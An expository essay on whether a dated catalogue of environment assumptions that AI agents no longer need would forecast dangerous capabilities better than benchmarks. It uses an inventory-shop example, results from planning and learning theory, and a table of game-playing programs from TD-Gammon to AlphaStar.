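# Environment assumptions AI agents no longer need, as a forecasting signal

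## The five environment assumptions and what it means to drop one

An AI agent is a computer program that repeatedly observes its environment and acts on it to achieve a goal. The environment is everything the agent observes and acts on, such as a chessboard, a web browser or a company's computer network. Researchers usually build and test agents in environments that are simpler than the real world. Each simplification is an environment assumption, a condition that the task guarantees. Five such assumptions are common. The agent can observe everything that matters (observability). It is given, or can compute, what its actions do and what counts as success (known rules). The task ends soon (a short horizon). The rules stay the same while the agent works (stationarity). Nobody else in the environment has goals of their own (a single-agent setting).

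An agent has dropped one of the five assumptions when it succeeds at a task where that assumption is false. A dated list of such successes, with the evidence for each, would show which assumptions agents no longer need. Would that list forecast dangerous AI capabilities better than benchmark scores do?

### The textbook classification

The five assumptions trace back to the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Its second chapter, *Intelligent Agents* (Russell and Norvig, 1995), sorted environments by five questions: whether the agent's sensors can detect the complete state of the environment, whether the current state and the agent's action fully determine the next state, whether each decision is independent of the others, whether the environment stays the same while the agent is deciding, and whether there is a limited number of distinct observations and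 actions. By the book's third edition in 2010, the chapter had seven distinctions, having added whether there are other agents and whether the environment's rules are known. Its standard example of a hard environment is taxi driving, which is the harder case on every distinction except the last, since the driver mostly knows how cars and roads behave.

| Assumption | Nearest textbook distinction | Difference |
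|---|---|---|
| Observability | Fully or partially observable | None |
| Known rules | Known or unknown | The rules also cover what counts as success |
| Short horizon | Episodic or sequential | The textbook asks whether one decision affects later ones; the horizon is how long this goes on |
| Stationarity | None | A "static" environment in the textbook waits while the agent thinks; a stationary one keeps the same rules |
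| Single-agent setting | Single agent or multiagent | None |

The textbook comes closest to discussing stationarity in an aside about a robot that sorts parts on a conveyor belt. The robot normally judges each part separately, but if a large batch of defective parts comes through, it should detect the change in the defect rate and adjust. On success, the fourth edition of *Intelligent Agents* adds that the performance measure may be unknown, because the designer is unsure how to write it down or does not know whose preferences will matter.

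The five assumptions leave out two difficulties that the textbook lists, chance and continuous motion. The usual mathematics of agents already allows for chance, and continuous motion matters less to software that types one command at a time. A forecaster worried mainly about drones would want to add continuous motion back, along with the difficulty of acting in an environment that changes while the agent is deciding.

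Russell (2019) gave an even closer version in *Human Compatible*, a book on the control of AI. His list includes the length of the horizon, which ranges from emergency braking, to a chess game of about a hundred moves, to a taxi ride with hundreds of thousands of decisions. He counted 192 types of problem from the combinations of choices on the list. Five yes-or-no assumptions give 32, which is cruder, but a person could fill in a table of that size.

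### A shop with all five assumptions true

The standard formal model of an agent acting in an environment is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R that scores each step, and a horizon H, the number of steps. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action, so the agent can ignore earlier ones. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over the H steps. In the basic version, P and R never change, and the agent knows both, sees the state at every step, and acts alone.

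Ordering stock for a shop is a classical use of this model, as *Reinforcement Learning in Economics and Finance* (2020) notes. In the formulation of *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025), the state is the number y of units on the shelf, the action is the number q to buy, and customers then ask for d units. Afterwards the shelf holds max(y + q − d, 0), and the day's reward is

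p × min(d, y + q) − c × q − b × max(d − y − q, 0) − h × max(y + q − d, 0).

The shop earns the price p on each unit it sells. It pays c for each unit it buys, b for each sale it misses and h for each unit left over.

Suppose that a unit sells for 10 dollars and costs 6, that a missed sale costs 2 and that a leftover unit costs 1. Between one and ten customers come each day, every number equally likely, and each wants one unit. With all five assumptions true, the agent can count the shelf, knows all of these figures, has no rivals and trades for a single day, after which unsold stock is worth nothing. (*ORL* (2019), a set of test problems for learning agents, also gives no value to stock at the end of a run.)

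The agent only has to decide how many units should be on the shelf at opening. A fifth unit sells with probability 0.6. If it sells, the shop makes 4 dollars and avoids the 2-dollar penalty; if it doesn't, the shop loses 7 dollars. The average gain is 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 7 = 0.80 dollars, so the fifth unit is worth buying. A sixth unit sells half the time and loses 50 cents on average, so the agent fills the shelf to five.

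### Removing the assumptions one at a time

The horizon comes first because the other difficulties take time to appear. If the shop trades for thirty days instead of one, a leftover unit saves 6 dollars on the next morning's order, so the loss on an unsold unit drops from 7 dollars to 1. The agent should now fill the shelf to nine on each of the first 28 days, to eight on day 29 and to five only on day 30. On an ordinary mid-month day, an agent that kept its one-day policy would make 12 dollars, while the better policy makes 17.80. Only H has changed in the formal model, but the agent now has to value what today's decision leaves for tomorrow.

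The next assumption to drop is that the agent can observe the full state. Dropping it adds a set of observations and a rule that gives the probability of each observation in each state. The result is a partially observable Markov decision process. *Learning to track environment state via predictive autoencoding* (Andrecki and Taylor, 2021) describes an observation as a projection of the world's state onto the much smaller space that the agent's sensors can register. In the shop, the agent now sees only the till. It stocked nine units this morning, but on one day in five thieves steal three of them before opening, so it starts with a 20 percent probability of theft. The till then shows six sales, which means the shelf holds either three units or none. If all nine units were there at opening, exactly six customers came, which has probability 0.1. If only six were there, six or more customers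 came, which has probability 0.5. Bayes' rule raises the probability of theft to 56 percent, and the agent has to decide what to order using that estimate. Although counting the shelf sells nothing, paying an employee to do it is now a sensible action too.

When the rules are withheld instead, the agent can count the shelf again, but it no longer has P or R. It knows only that its shop is one of many possible shops, each with its own pattern of demand and its own costs. *Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsically Motivated Feedback Graph for Lost-sales Inventory Control* (2024) works with the usual case, in which customers who find an empty shelf leave and nobody records what they wanted, so the till records sales but not unmet demand. An agent that stocks five units sells out on 60 percent of days, and the till shows five sales on each of them. Those readings fit the true pattern of demand,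 for which nine is the right stock level. They also fit a pattern in which no more than five customers ever come, for which five is right. To find out which pattern holds, the agent must overstock and pay to store what it doesn't sell, a trade-off that *Learning in structured MDPs with convex cost functions* (2019) puts at the center of the problem. The reward may be just as hard to determine, because the 2 dollars for a missed sale stand for lost goodwill, which doesn't appear on any receipt.

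Now suppose the agent has the rules again, but they change over time, so P becomes Pₜ. If the agent knows the schedule of changes, as with a Christmas rush, it can treat the date as part of the state, and the rule is fixed again. The assumption really fails when the change is unannounced. Suppose an office opens next door on day 15 and brings in ten more customers a day. The best shelf level rises from nine to nineteen. An agent that still stocks nine sells out every day and sees only a run of good days. But an agent that keeps checking could detect the change, because five sell-outs in a row would have a probability of 1 in 3,125 under the old demand.

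The last change adds players. Each of n players chooses an action, the next state depends on all the actions, and each player has its own reward function. Game theorists call this a Markov game. Customers who arrive at random don't count as players, however many there are. The test in the third edition of *Intelligent Agents* is whether the other party's behavior is best described as maximizing a measure whose value depends on what the agent does. A supplier passes that test. Suppose it notices that the shop fills its shelf whatever the price, and raises the price from 6 dollars to 9. An agent that treats the price as something it can't influence finds that its best response is to stock eight units instead of nine. Its profit falls from 17.80 dollars a day to 1.80, and the supplier has good reason to keep the price at 9 dollars. An agent that treats the supplier as a player might hold back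 orders for a week or find a second supplier.

### Whether the agent copes or somebody has helped

An agent has dropped an assumption only if it performs well in an environment where the assumption fails. The shop with thieves has no reliable stock count, whichever agent runs it. An agent that trusts the records and loses money there still needs observability, while one that makes good profits by tracking its uncertainty about the stock or sending someone to count has dropped it. If the owner installs a camera that reports the true count every hour, profits recover and the result looks the same from outside. But the owner has restored the assumption, so these profits don't show that the agent can work without it.

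Designers do this all the time, often openly and for good reasons. In *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025), deliveries take a random number of days, but the arrival date isn't hidden from the agent. The simulation draws the delivery time as soon as the agent orders, and the state that the agent sees includes a list of incoming orders by arrival date. A real shopkeeper would often have to guess. The simulation also limits orders to multiples of ten, and action masking helps the agent further by using human knowledge to rule out some actions before it chooses.

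Russell and Norvig illustrate the underlying point with a clock. If the maker knows that the owner will fly to Australia on a certain date, the maker can build in a mechanism that resets the hands that day. The clock then does the right thing, but the intelligence seems to belong to its designer. Their other example is a dung beetle that goes through the motions of plugging its nest even after someone takes away the ball of dung it was going to use. The assumption that the ball is still there came from evolution, and the beetle fails when that assumption is false.

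For today's agents, the helper is often the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A harness that splits a month-long project into hour-long pieces has shortened the horizon. One that keeps an up-to-date map of every machine the agent has visited has restored some observability. Whether such help should disqualify a success depends on who could supply it elsewhere. If the harness works on any project, an attacker can use it too, so it seems right to credit the model and harness together with dropping the assumption. They shouldn't get that credit if someone who already knew the answer wrote the plan.

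The assumption of known rules needs extra care because, according to the 2010 edition of the textbook, it strictly describes what the agent or its designer knows, not the environment itself. For example, a test may withhold the manual for a common piece of software from a language model that saw the manual in training. The model's success then doesn't show that it can manage without knowing the rules.

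### The forecasting claim

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and a benchmark score is usually the share of tasks that a model gets right in a given harness. This average can hide what the catalogue would record. In a test of 100 shops, ten of which have thieves, one agent might succeed in all 90 honest shops and none of the others, while another succeeds in 80 honest shops and all ten with thieves. Both would score 90 percent. A capability index averages further by merging many benchmarks into one number.

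A single measure of intelligence may forecast quite well for general AI models if their abilities tend to rise and fall together, which should be tested by measurement. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) objected to any single scale of machine intelligence because a search engine has an excellent memory but cannot plan, while a chess program plans very well but has no memory. This objection is weaker for systems that do many things. Russell grants in *Human Compatible* that IQ makes sense for people to the extent that their abilities rise and fall together.

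The forecast target is a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biology, if someone misused it or nobody controlled it. A system can have such an ability for months before anyone comes to harm, and harm may never follow.

The strongest version of the claim for the catalogue is that real-world harm happens where none of the five assumptions holds. An intruder in a company's network, for example, sees only the machines it has already probed. It has no manual for the company's own software and no signal that tells it when it has found what it came for. The work takes days or weeks, during which administrators change passwords and install updates, and a security team tries to throw the intruder out. An agent that still needs any one of the five assumptions will fail at this. On this view, each assumption that agents drop removes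 a barrier, and once they have dropped all five, nothing about the environment prevents them from doing serious harm. Until then, any assumption they still need is a reason to expect no harm of this kind yet, and each one they drop is a further warning.

The closest published remark to this is Russell's, that progress toward general AI comes from methods that "require fewer and weaker assumptions" and so apply to more problems. He was describing research, and the step from general to dangerous is an inference. He also describes how an engineer may treat a steel beam as perfectly rigid, calculate the forces on it, and check that forces of that size would bend a real beam only a little. Engineers keep removing unrealistic assumptions until the remaining ones are true enough. Even then, a successful test does not prove that the finished system will work in other circumstances. Likewise, an agent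 that has broken into one network may not be able to break into others.

The claim's first premise can be challenged. Many real networks have no security team watching and change little from month to month, and an attacker can choose to target those. A person can also supply what the agent lacks. Someone who wants to make a pathogen may need only advice from a model, and can do the observing, waiting and adapting themselves. In both cases, harm occurs while the agent still needs some of the assumptions, so a forecaster who relied on the catalogue would get no warning. A simple count of dropped assumptions could also mislead because, according to theory, dropping some of the five makes a problem far harder than dropping others.

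In 2019 Russell wrote that researchers had tools for each difficulty on his list but no general method for handling them all at once. An agent might track stolen stock in one test, learn unknown demand in a second and bargain with a supplier in a third, and still go broke in a shop with all three problems. A catalogue could therefore list all five assumptions as dropped, each in a different task, without establishing that any agent can work in the one environment out of 32 where all five are false.

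## How much harder each dropped assumption makes a problem in theory

Theorists have two ways to measure how much harder a problem gets when they drop an assumption. In complexity theory, they measure the computing time or memory a program needs to find the best policy, given a full description of the problem. In learning theory, they measure regret, which is how much less reward an agent gets than the best policy would because it has to learn the rules as it goes. Most results in both fields concern the worst problem in a large class, which may be far harder than a typical one.

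### Hidden state

An agent that can't see the state can act on a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, as the shop's agent did with theft. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra illustrated this in *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1998) with two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the reward door earns the agent 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses it 100. The agent can also listen, which loses it 1 point and gives the tiger's correct position 85 percent of the time.

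The agent starts with a 0.5 probability that the tiger is behind each door. After it hears the tiger on the left once, its probability for "left" rises to 0.85. Opening the other door would earn 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average, so the agent should listen again. If the second sound agrees, the probability rises to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and opening the door earns 6.7 points on average. If the second sound disagrees, the probability falls back to 0.5. The best long-run policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. When the sound is right only 65 percent of the time, the agent should wait for a lead of five, which requires listening about 15 times on average instead of 2.7.

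With two doors, the belief is a single probability. But a network of twenty machines, each with or without a certain flaw, has about a million possible states, and a belief about it must include a probability for each. The policy then has to cover every belief the agent might reach.

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows how much harder planning becomes when the agent can't see the full state. When it can, a program can find the best policy in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. When the agent sees only part of the state and the horizon is finite, the problem is PSPACE-complete. It is then among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. However long the designers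 spend computing in advance, the agent probably can't carry out the best policy with a polynomial amount of time and memory.

Planning is easier (NP-complete) for an agent with no sensors because its plan is a fixed list of actions, but the agent would do much worse at most tasks. Complexity classes measure the work of finding the best policy, and an agent's success also depends on how good that policy is.

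If the horizon has no limit either, the problem can become unsolvable. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves that when an agent has only probabilistic information about the state and an infinite or indefinite time to act, no algorithm can always determine whether it has a plan that succeeds with more than a given probability. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (Rote, 2024) shows that this holds even when there are only seven states and a handful of actions, the agent observes nothing, and only the starting probabilities vary.

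This matters less in practice when later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Kaelbling and colleagues note that planning over a long enough finite horizon then comes as close as desired to the best possible result. Madani and colleagues' proof that even approximate answers cannot be computed in general applies only when later rewards count in full.

### Several agents with separate views

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues) studies two or more agents that share a goal but have different observations. Finding their best joint policy is NEXP-complete, even when the horizon is shorter than the number of states and the agents' pooled observations would reveal the whole state. NEXP-complete problems have been proved to lack fast algorithms, and they probably take more than exponential time to solve. Most theorists believe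 that PSPACE-complete problems also lack fast algorithms, but nobody has proved it.

A single agent can pick the best action for each belief separately. With two agents, the best action for one depends on what the other would do after observations the first hasn't seen, so they have to choose their whole policies together. Suppose each agent gets one of two observations after each step and always has two actions. Over five steps, each must plan for 31 possible observation histories, which allows about two billion policies per agent and more than four quintillion pairs of policies. The proof uses a tiling puzzle. Each agent privately receives the location of one square on an enormous board and must name the tile that belongs there. The agents can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if they have agreed in advance on a valid tiling of the entire board.

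These agents are teammates, but the single-agent assumption also rules out rivals. A rival that follows a fixed rule needs no separate theorem, because the agent can treat it as part of the environment, with the rival's memory and plans as hidden state. If the rival adapts, the environment's rules keep changing from the agent's point of view. The single-agent assumption therefore overlaps in theory with observability and stationarity, and a catalogue that counts all three separately may count the same difficulty twice.

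### Unknown rules and changing rules

*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) gives an algorithm for an agent that starts without the rules. Its regret, the reward it loses compared with the best it could do knowing the rules, is at most of order D × S × √(A × T) after T steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. S and A are the numbers of states and actions. D, the diameter, is the average number of steps needed to get from one state to another, for the pair where this takes longest. No algorithm can guarantee a regret below the order of √(D × S × A × T). Because the regret grows with the square root of T, an agent that runs 100 times as long loses only ten times as much, or a tenth as much per step. The agent therefore does worst early on and eventually performs nearly as well as if it had known the rules. The guarantee requires a finite diameter,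 so that the agent can recover from any mistake.

Even the starting problem can take a very long time to learn. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that an agent needs on the order of S × A × H³ / ε² runs to come within ε of the best total reward, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps per run. This assumes that each step earns between 0 and 1 and that the rules may differ between steps. For a shop that holds up to ten units, orders up to ten and trades for thirty days, with ε set to 10 percent of the highest conceivable reward, the formula gives 363,000 months, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. A real shopkeeper would learn the trade in a season, because they know that customers come in regardless of how full the stockroom is. The bound is much larger because it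 also covers problems where nothing learned at one stock level or on one day applies to any other.

Problems get harder still when the rules change. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, studied a gambler who repeatedly chooses among k slot machines with unknown average payouts, which is a Markov decision process with only one state. They capped the total change in payouts at a variation budget V, where the total is the largest change in any machine's average payout from each round to the next, summed over all T rounds. In the worst case, every policy loses at least on the order of (k × V)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), and their own policy nearly achieves this. With fixed payouts, the loss is of order √T. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

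The extra loss comes from having to choose between remembering and forgetting old observations. They help average out luck but may be out of date, so the gambler has to keep retesting machines that looked bad before. If the payouts never settle down and V grows in proportion to T, the loss also grows in proportion to T, and the average loss per play never shrinks to zero. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020) extends the T^(2/3) lower bound to problems with many states. *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that in such problems, making one action more valuable may alter the best action in almost every other state, so an agent that stored its policy as a table would essentially have to start again.

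However, Besbes and colleagues also cite earlier results in which the best machine changes only a fixed number of times, and the loss is again of order √T. How fast the rules change matters at least as much as whether they change, and a yes-or-no entry in the catalogue would not record the speed.

### Long horizons

A long horizon adds little difficulty by itself. If the agent knows the rules and sees the state, the standard method works backward from the last step, so doubling the horizon only doubles the work. The exception is a horizon that is huge compared with the rest of the problem. A horizon of a billion steps takes only ten digits to write down. When the problem's size includes the number of digits in the horizon rather than the number of steps, Pérez, Shirmohammadi and colleagues proved that planning is EXPTIME-complete, which means it must take exponential time in the worst case.

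Learning theorists once expected long horizons to make learning harder. In 2018 Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of runs an agent needs must grow at least as some power of the horizon, even if the total reward per run stays between 0 and 1. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) refuted this with an algorithm for which the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. A longer run also supplies more data. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) obtained a nearly optimal guarantee that doesn't depend on the horizon, although for the thirty-day shop it would become useful only after hundreds of billions of runs. The guarantee also requires the rules to be the same at every step. If they can vary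 from step to step, a penalty that grows with √H is generally unavoidable.

The more familiar argument about long tasks is that small error rates compound. An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.99 completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37 percent of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) applies the same formula to unreliable websites and other services. Its example is a purchasing agent that finds suppliers, compares them, asks about changes to the product, negotiates, pays and checks the delivery. If each of the six steps works 90 percent of the time, the whole purchase works 53 percent of the time. The formula assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never retries.

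An agent that can retry failed steps completes far more of its tasks. If it notices every failed step and gets one more attempt at it, a step fails for good once in 10,000 times, and the agent completes 99 percent of its 100-step tasks. If it notices only half of its mistakes, and the others ruin the task, it completes 60 percent. Ding and Wang, who work at Alibaba and want environments to be more predictable for agents, object that retries use up a limited budget and so can't stop the decline. They are right about very long tasks. At 10,000 steps, even the agent that notices every mistake is back at 37 percent.

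An agent's ability to recover from mistakes also depends on the environment. Software that reports each error clearly makes long tasks much easier, while an intruder who sets off an alarm may not get a second attempt. So an agent's success on a long task may be partly due to good observability.

### An agent with few of the assumptions left

The limiting case is a definition of intelligence that Legg and Hutter published in 2007. They scored an agent π by its performance in every environment μ that a computer could simulate:

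Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × (expected total reward of π in μ)

The total reward in each environment is at most 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. AIXI, an agent Hutter proposed in 2000, has the highest score. At each step AIXI considers every program that fits its history of actions and observations, gives more weight to shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

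AIXI doesn't need to see the state, because it works from its entire history, and it starts without knowing what its actions do. Changing rules and other agents are no special obstacle if a program could generate them. Another AIXI doesn't meet this condition, because no program can compute it. The horizon is a fixed lifetime of any length.

AIXI still relies on part of the known-rules assumption, because it receives its reward as a number at every step and never has to work out what counts as success. It also needs unlimited computing power and an environment that a program could simulate. AIXI is assumed to be separate from its environment, so it can't consider that something there might damage or modify it. This assumption of separation isn't among the catalogue's five, but it is false for any agent that runs on a computer it can alter.

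AIXI offers limited support for the catalogue. It shows that the five conditions mostly limit what an agent can do with the computing power and experience it has, rather than what an ideal agent could do. But Legg and Hutter's measure is a weighted average over environments, so it is closer in form to a capability index than to a list of dropped assumptions.

### From theorems to forecasts

These results are probably a weak guide to when real agents will succeed. The hard cases come from tiling and word puzzles that mathematicians deliberately built into the environment, and few companies' networks contain anything similar. Most of the theorems also concern the best policy, while an intruder needs only one that works. Zhang and colleagues themselves write that learning algorithms often do far better in practice than their worst-case guarantees suggest.

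Prior knowledge widens the gap. An agent that arrives at the two doors with a well-founded belief of 0.97 about which one hides the tiger doesn't need to listen. Similarly, a language model trained on the manuals for thousands of programs may start near the level that the agents in the regret theorems reach only after learning. The theorems become relevant again when that knowledge is wrong or missing. If the tiger is behind the other door, the confident agent opens that door and loses 100 points.

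Theory only partly settles the order in which agents should drop the assumptions. Computing time and lost reward have no common scale, so nobody can rank hidden state against changing rules. Even within complexity theory, the ranking depends on the type of policy and on how the problem is written down. *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997) shows that, depending on these two factors, finite-horizon problems range from ones that many processors could quickly solve together to ones that need exponential memory.

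The firmest predictions come from cases where one class of problems contains another. Fixed rules are a special case of changing rules, with a variation budget of zero. An agent that can learn any changing rules can therefore learn any fixed ones, which suggests that agents should stop needing known rules before they stop needing fixed ones. But this argument applies to whole classes of problems, and the catalogue records single successes. An agent might well cope with a small update to familiar software before it can learn an unfamiliar program that never changes.

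For the same reason, dropping several assumptions makes a problem at least as hard as dropping any one of them, and can make it much harder. A long horizon adds little difficulty when the rules are fixed and the state is visible, but it makes learning harder when the rules vary from step to step. An unlimited horizon with hidden state can make the problem impossible for any algorithm to solve. A catalogue based on this theory would have an entry for each of the 32 combinations, and each entry would record how much was hidden, how fast the rules changed and whether the agent could undo its mistakes.

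## What game-playing programs and robotaxis dropped, and when

Games provide the longest dated record of agents working without environment assumptions. The table below covers eleven well-known game-playing programs and Waymo's robotaxis. "Kept" means the assumption was true where the system got its best-known result, so that result can't show whether the system needed it. The horizon counts as long if one run takes thousands of decisions.

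| Year | System | Observability | Known rules | Short horizon | Stationarity | Single-agent setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | TD-Gammon (backgammon) | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| 1997 | Deep Blue (chess) | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| 2016 | AlphaGo (Go) | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| 2017 | Libratus (two-player poker) | Dropped | Kept | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
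| 2017 | AlphaZero (chess, shogi, Go) | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| 2019 | OpenAI Five (Dota 2) | Dropped | Partly | Dropped | Kept | Dropped |
| 2019 | Pluribus (six-player poker) | Dropped | Kept | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| 2019 | AlphaStar (StarCraft II) | Dropped | Partly | Dropped | Kept | Dropped |
| 2019 | MuZero (board games, Atari) | Kept | Partly | Partly | Kept | Dropped |
| 2022 | Cicero (Diplomacy) | Partly | Kept | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
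| 2023 | DreamerV3 (Minecraft) | Dropped | Partly | Dropped | Kept | Kept |
| 2026 | Waymo robotaxis | Dropped | Kept | Dropped | Partly | Dropped |

These entries are inferences from published results, and a few could reasonably be marked the opposite way. The stationarity column is the emptiest, and none of the game-playing programs dropped that assumption.

### Board games and learned rules

The first assumption that game-playing programs dropped was the single-agent one. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) dates the early milestones to backgammon in 1992, chess in 1997 and Go in 2016. TD-Gammon learned backgammon largely by playing against itself. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

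A lone opponent in a board game is unusually easy to deal with, though, because one player wins exactly what the other loses. Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain that every such game has a strategy, called a Nash equilibrium, that doesn't lose on average whatever the opponent does, provided the players take turns at any advantage the rules give one side. In rock-paper-scissors, the strategy is to play each option a third of the time. A program that gets close to the equilibrium doesn't have to work out who it is playing or what they want.

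AlphaGo began by imitating human games. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go entirely by playing against itself. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on machine learning and games, describes it as the first program to be both general and strong. It also relied less on brute force. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program that it beat, examined 70 million. AlphaZero no longer needed human games or expert advice, but its row in the table is the same as Deep Blue's because the catalogue has no column for that change.

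All of these programs chose moves by looking ahead, using the rules of the game to work out where each move would lead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that looks ahead using a model it has learned instead of the rules. The model has three parts. The first turns MuZero's input into a list of numbers called an internal state. The second takes an internal state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next internal state. The third predicts, from any internal state, which moves are promising and how the game will end. MuZero simulates a sequence of moves by applying the second part repeatedly, and it runs 800 of these simulations before each move in a board game.

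Training adjusts all three parts of MuZero together so that their predictions over five steps match what happened in its own games and what its searches recommended. The internal state doesn't have to resemble a real board, as long as the predictions are right. MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games. On 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times that of human testers, and it beat the previous best program on 42 of them.

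MuZero gets only a "partly" for known rules because it practiced each game at length before Schrittwieser and colleagues scored it. It saw 20 billion frames of each Atari game, which at 60 frames per second is more than ten years of continuous play. A version trained on less data used 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days, and its median score was about seven times the human one. Tests such as ARC-AGI-3 are harder in this respect because they put agents into unfamiliar games. MuZero also received its score from the game, so it never had to work out what counted as success. It gets a "partly" for horizon too, because Atari games can take thousands of decisions but most award points every few seconds.

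MuZero's model predicts a single outcome for each action, and Schrittwieser and colleagues left chance events for later work. They also say their method doesn't directly address games with hidden information, such as poker. Other researchers had already solved that problem with programs that knew the rules.

### Hidden cards

Poker programs learn by a method called counterfactual regret minimization. If a program plays rock against paper, it loses a point. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won, so the program's regret is 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In a common version of the method, it next plays scissors with probability two-thirds and paper with probability one-third. The program adds up its regrets over many rounds against a copy of itself, and its average strategy approaches the equilibrium, which is to play each move one-third of the time.

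After each practice hand, the poker program calculates what every other action would have earned at each decision. It can do this because it has the rules and the strategies of all the copies of itself at the table. It keeps one set of regrets for all the deals that look the same from its seat, so it learns to play well on average over the hidden cards.

Looking ahead is harder with hidden cards. A chess program can look several moves ahead and estimate the value of the position it reaches, but Brown and Sandholm show that positions in a game with hidden information have no fixed value. If a program assumes that its opponent will play rock, paper and scissors equally often, always playing rock looks as good as any other strategy, but it loses if the opponent switches to paper. Libratus, their two-player program, avoided the problem by looking ahead only when it could calculate to the end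 of the hand. Pluribus, which played against five opponents, assumed that each player might continue with the strategy Pluribus had computed in advance or with one of three variants that folded, called or raised more often.

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals over 20 days. Carnegie Mellon University, where Brown and Sandholm worked, reports that Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). The university also reports that in 2019 Pluribus beat 13 professionals over 10,000 hands, playing five of them at a time.

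This method has no theoretical guarantee of working in such games with more than two players, and computing an equilibrium is believed to be intractable in general. But Brown and Sandholm estimate that computing Pluribus's advance strategy would have cost about $144 on rented machines, so six-player poker seems much easier than the worst cases theorists study.

The designers simplified the game for Pluribus too. It considered one to 14 bet sizes at a time, although the rules allow any whole-dollar bet from $100 to $10,000. It also treated similar hands as identical when planning later rounds of betting, and it played a fixed strategy that didn't adapt to opponents' habits. Libratus had a module that improved its strategy over time, according to Brown and Sandholm's *Libratus*, but neither program faced a change in the rules.

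### Long games with hidden maps

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. The agent OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions in a typical 45-minute game, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess and 150 in Go. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none, and then won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against the public. Berner and colleagues counted the 3,140 games that the human team quit as wins. Without those games, the win rate is 99.0 percent.

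Copies of one neural network controlled the five characters. The game shows teammates the same parts of the map, so the copies had nearly identical information. This avoided the problem of teammates with separate views, which Bernstein and colleagues had proved to be so hard.

OpenAI's engineers made the task easier in other ways. They supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and removed items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts decided which items to buy. Instead of watching the screen, the agent received about 16,000 numbers describing everything its team could see, information a human has to click around the map to gather. The engineers also used their knowledge of the game to write a reward that gave credit for steps toward winning, such as collecting resources. Berner and colleagues write that these extra rewards were important for successful training.

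The rules did change during the project, because the game's publisher released updates. After each major change to the game or to their own code, the engineers converted the old network into one that fitted the new version, with as little loss of skill as possible, and then continued training it. They performed this "surgery" more than 20 times in ten months, and moved to a new version of the game only eight days before the match against OG. Because the engineers noticed each change and arranged the retraining, this doesn't show that the agent could have coped with a rule change during a match, so stationarity counts as kept. A second agent, trained for two months on the final version alone, beat the original in more than 98 percent of games, so the repeated surgery had apparently left the original weaker than it could have been.

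Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, dropped more of the simplifying assumptions. StarCraft II is a war game in which players see only part of the map and take thousands of actions in about ten minutes. Their program, AlphaStar, played the full game through a camera view like a human's and was limited to 22 actions every five seconds. It ranked above 99.8 percent of active players on the official European server.

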